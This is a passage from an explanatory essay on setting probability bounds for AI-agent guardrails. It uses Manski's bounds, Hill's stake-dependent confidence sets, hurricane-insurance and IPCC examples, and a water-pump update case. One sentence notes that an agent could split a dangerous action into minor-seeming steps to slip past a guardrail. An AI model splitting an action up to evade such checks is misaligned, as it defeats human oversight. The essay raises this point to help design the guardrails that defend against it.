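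Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the boundary. Manski describes how researchers who combine climate models usually include the models of whichever teams decide to take part, an approach one climate scientist calls "model democracy". They have no agreed criteria for leaving a model out, so the range of results depends partly on who volunteered. A guardrail's range could similarly depend on which hypotheses its designers happened to write down or a neural network happened to learn.

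The prior can also change which hypotheses are in the plausible set. Some AI researchers consider it rational to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A hidden dependency makes the account of the pumps more complicated, so a prior that favoured simplicity would assign that hypothesis a lower probability before anyone had examined the controllers, and could exclude it from the set.

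### Weak assumptions and wide bounds

Manski calls the trade-off between useful and believable conclusions the law of decreasing credibility. The more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less reason others have to believe it. He often illustrates the law with missing data, which every guardrail produces when it refuses an action.

Suppose a guardrail has permitted 9,000 updates, 9 of which caused harm, and refused 1,000 others. The designers want to know what the harm rate would have been if all 10,000 had gone ahead. If we ignore chance variation, the answer depends on what they assume about the refused updates:

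| Assumption about the refused updates | Harm rate if all 10,000 had gone ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 to 0.1009 |
| At most ten times as dangerous as the permitted ones | 0.0009 to 0.0019 |
| Exactly as dangerous as the permitted ones | 0.001 |

The range in the first row needs no justification, but collecting more records will not narrow it if the guardrail keeps refusing a tenth of the updates. The last row gives an exact answer that is hard to believe, because the guardrail refused updates that looked dangerous. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers, but he later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

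Designers can also choose an assumption between these extremes. To show that the overall rate is no higher than 0.01, they need only assume that the refused updates were at most 91 times as dangerous as the permitted ones. They might well be able to defend such a weak assumption. An advantage of working with bounds is that designers can start from the decision and find the weakest assumption that would support it.

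For an unprecedented harm, there are no permitted actions to compare with. Without assumptions, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so any upper bound below 1 comes entirely from assumptions. Manski's law doesn't determine which assumptions are credible enough. Manski admits that credibility is hard to define, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other.

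### Larger sets for higher stakes

In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Richard Bradley objects that the prevailing theories take the size of the set of probabilities as given, although people have to settle it before they can make a reasonable decision. He builds on Brian Hill's proposal that the size should depend on what is at stake.

Under Hill's proposal, a decision-maker starts with nested sets of probabilities. The larger the set, the more confident the decision-maker can be that it contains the truth. The decision-maker chooses how much confidence each level of stakes requires, then uses the smallest set that provides it. A guardrail might need only low confidence to permit a cosmetic change to a control panel, but high confidence to permit an update that could cut off a city's water.

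Roussos and colleagues apply this to an insurer selling a single contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes. The weighted average of the ten models' probabilities is 0.0072, which gives a minimum premium of $5,720, of which $5,000 covers the cost of holding capital. Underwriters who distrust such averages sometimes double the probability, which would raise the premium to $6,440.

The insurer instead starts with the best model and adds the others in order of skill. It decides this contract requires medium confidence, which means using the five best models. Their highest estimate is 0.0076, so the minimum premium is $5,760. This is $40 above the price based on the average, whereas doubling the probability adds $720.

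The example also shows how much judgement goes into setting the confidence levels. The insurer first planned to require eight models for high confidence, which gave a highest estimate of 0.0086. The modellers had doubts about the eighth model because it was built for another region, and the insurer did not want a decision to depend on it. The insurer therefore required nine models, which raised the highest estimate to 0.0091. This did not affect the choice for this contract, but an insurer with higher stakes would have had to charge more.

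For hurricanes, a mistake about the level is not very costly because the models roughly agree. For the pump update, suppose each level of confidence adds one of the three hypotheses:

| Confidence required | Upper probability of a hurricane strike | Upper probability of harm from the update |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0070 | 0.000001 |
| Medium | 0.0076 | 0.001 |
| High | 0.0091 | 0.2 |

Moving from low to high confidence raises the hurricane figure by 30% and the pump figure by a factor of 200,000. Hill's proposal gives designers a reason to use the larger set of hypotheses when more is at stake, but they still have to decide which hypotheses belong at each confidence level.

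The proposal has an important practical benefit, because designers can fix the relation between stakes and confidence before they see any particular action, so nobody can adjust α afterwards to let a favoured update through. A larger possible loss also makes the guardrail stricter in two ways, by lowering the cutoff r/L and enlarging the set. Designers can defend this by arguing that the cutoff reflects how bad the harm would be, while the size of the set reflects how sure they want to be about its probability. They would also have to assess the stakes of a whole plan, because an agent could otherwise split one dangerous action into steps that each seemed minor enough for a small set.

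Evidence about milder events may justify a smaller set. *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* extends Hill's approach to hazard assessment and notes that new data about frequent, low-intensity events can make experts more confident in a model without changing their best estimate. A good record of predicting brief drops in water pressure could likewise increase confidence in a guardrail's model, provided that the model is right about severe failures for the same reasons it is right about brief drops.

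Hill's approach helps least when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor. Roussos and colleagues discuss climate scientists who argue that nobody can rank the leading climate models, and that the full range of the models' results is only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. On that view, even the complete set of models supports only low confidence. A high-stakes decision would then need a wider probability range than the models provide, in the extreme case from 0 to 1. Unprecedented harms from capable AI agents would often raise the same problem.

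The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used expert judgement to allow for possibilities that none of the climate models simulate. It took ranges covering the middle 90% of model results and called them only "likely", which means a probability above 66%. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, examines how decision-makers can use the IPCC's assessments of probability and confidence. Guardrail designers could make a similar allowance for missing hypotheses without using a vacuous bound, but they would have to justify the size of the allowance. This would be harder for a new kind of AI agent, which has no equivalent of the long record of past climate that scientists can compare their models with.

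### Arguing about a hypothesis

Designers can trace a maximum to one hypothesis, which is an advantage. Of the three pump hypotheses, only the hidden dependency affects the maximum when removed alone, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.001. A guardrail could report the hypothesis responsible for the maximum with each refusal, so that engineers would know what to investigate. They could then search the controllers for undocumented scripts or ask the manufacturer what the old software does. A dispute over whether the probability of harm is 0.002 or 0.004 would not show them where to look.

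This is a good reason to make hypotheses explicit, but it applies to an average as well as to the maximum. Designers can also break an average down into the contributions of its hypotheses, and in this case the hidden dependency would again rank first. Neither method has this advantage if the hypotheses exist only inside a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The analysis is also less useful when the guardrail permits an action. No hypothesis in the plausible set then predicts too much harm, so there is no alarming hypothesis to report. Engineers can examine hypotheses that were narrowly excluded from the set, but not one that nobody thought of. A catch-all hypothesis doesn't solve this problem, because it gives no definite probability of harm.

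The charge that bounds merely move the validation problem is therefore right about permissions and largely wrong about refusals. Each kind of figure depends on different evidence:

| Figure | What designers must show before they rely on it to permit an action | What they do not have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The important hypotheses are in the set, and any errors in their weights and harm probabilities are too small to hide an average above the cutoff | Which hypothesis is true |
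| Maximum | The plausible set contains a hypothesis at least as pessimistic about this action as the truth | Exact weights for the hypotheses in the set |
| Conformal bound | The new case is exchangeable with enough past cases, and the records of harm are correct | Any hypotheses or priors |

A conformal bound requires the fewest assumptions about how the world works, but it limits how often harm gets through on average and gives little information about this particular update. Manski similarly criticises economists for estimating an effect that the data can establish instead of the one that matters for policy.

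### Choosing between 0.001 and 0.2

For the pump update, the choice between the two bounds depends on whether a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.01 is plausible enough to count. The maximum is 0.2 if α is 0.01 or lower, and 0.001 if α is higher. The engineers don't have to defend exactly 0.2, because any harm probability above the 0.01 cutoff would lead to the same refusal.

The theorem of Bengio and colleagues connects this choice to the protection that designers want. Suppose nobody has installed the update yet, so the posterior of the hidden dependency is still its prior, 0.01. For 95% protection if the dependency is real, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, which puts the hypothesis in the plausible set from the start. Designers who want this protection have in effect already decided to count the hypothesis, and they give up the protection if they set α at 0.05.

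The average depends on the same weight but has a different threshold, and it can be less sensitive than the maximum to errors in that weight. With a cutoff of 0.01, a guardrail that uses the average permits the update unless the right weight for the hidden dependency is at least nearly five times the assumed one. A guardrail that uses the maximum with α = 0.005 refuses the update, but would permit it if the right weight were less than half the assumed one. With α lowered to 0.0001, it would still refuse even if the assumed weight were almost a hundred times too high, but other alarming hypotheses with posteriors as low as one in 10,000 could then block the update.

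The engineers can learn more by inspecting the controllers for undocumented scripts, as in the earlier example. If they find one, the posterior of the hidden dependency rises to 0.092 and the average to 0.018, so both guardrails block the update. If they find nothing, the posterior falls to 0.0053, which is still just high enough for the maximum to block the update at α = 0.005. If a second, independent inspection also finds nothing, the posterior falls to 0.0028, the maximum drops to 0.001, and both guardrails permit the update.
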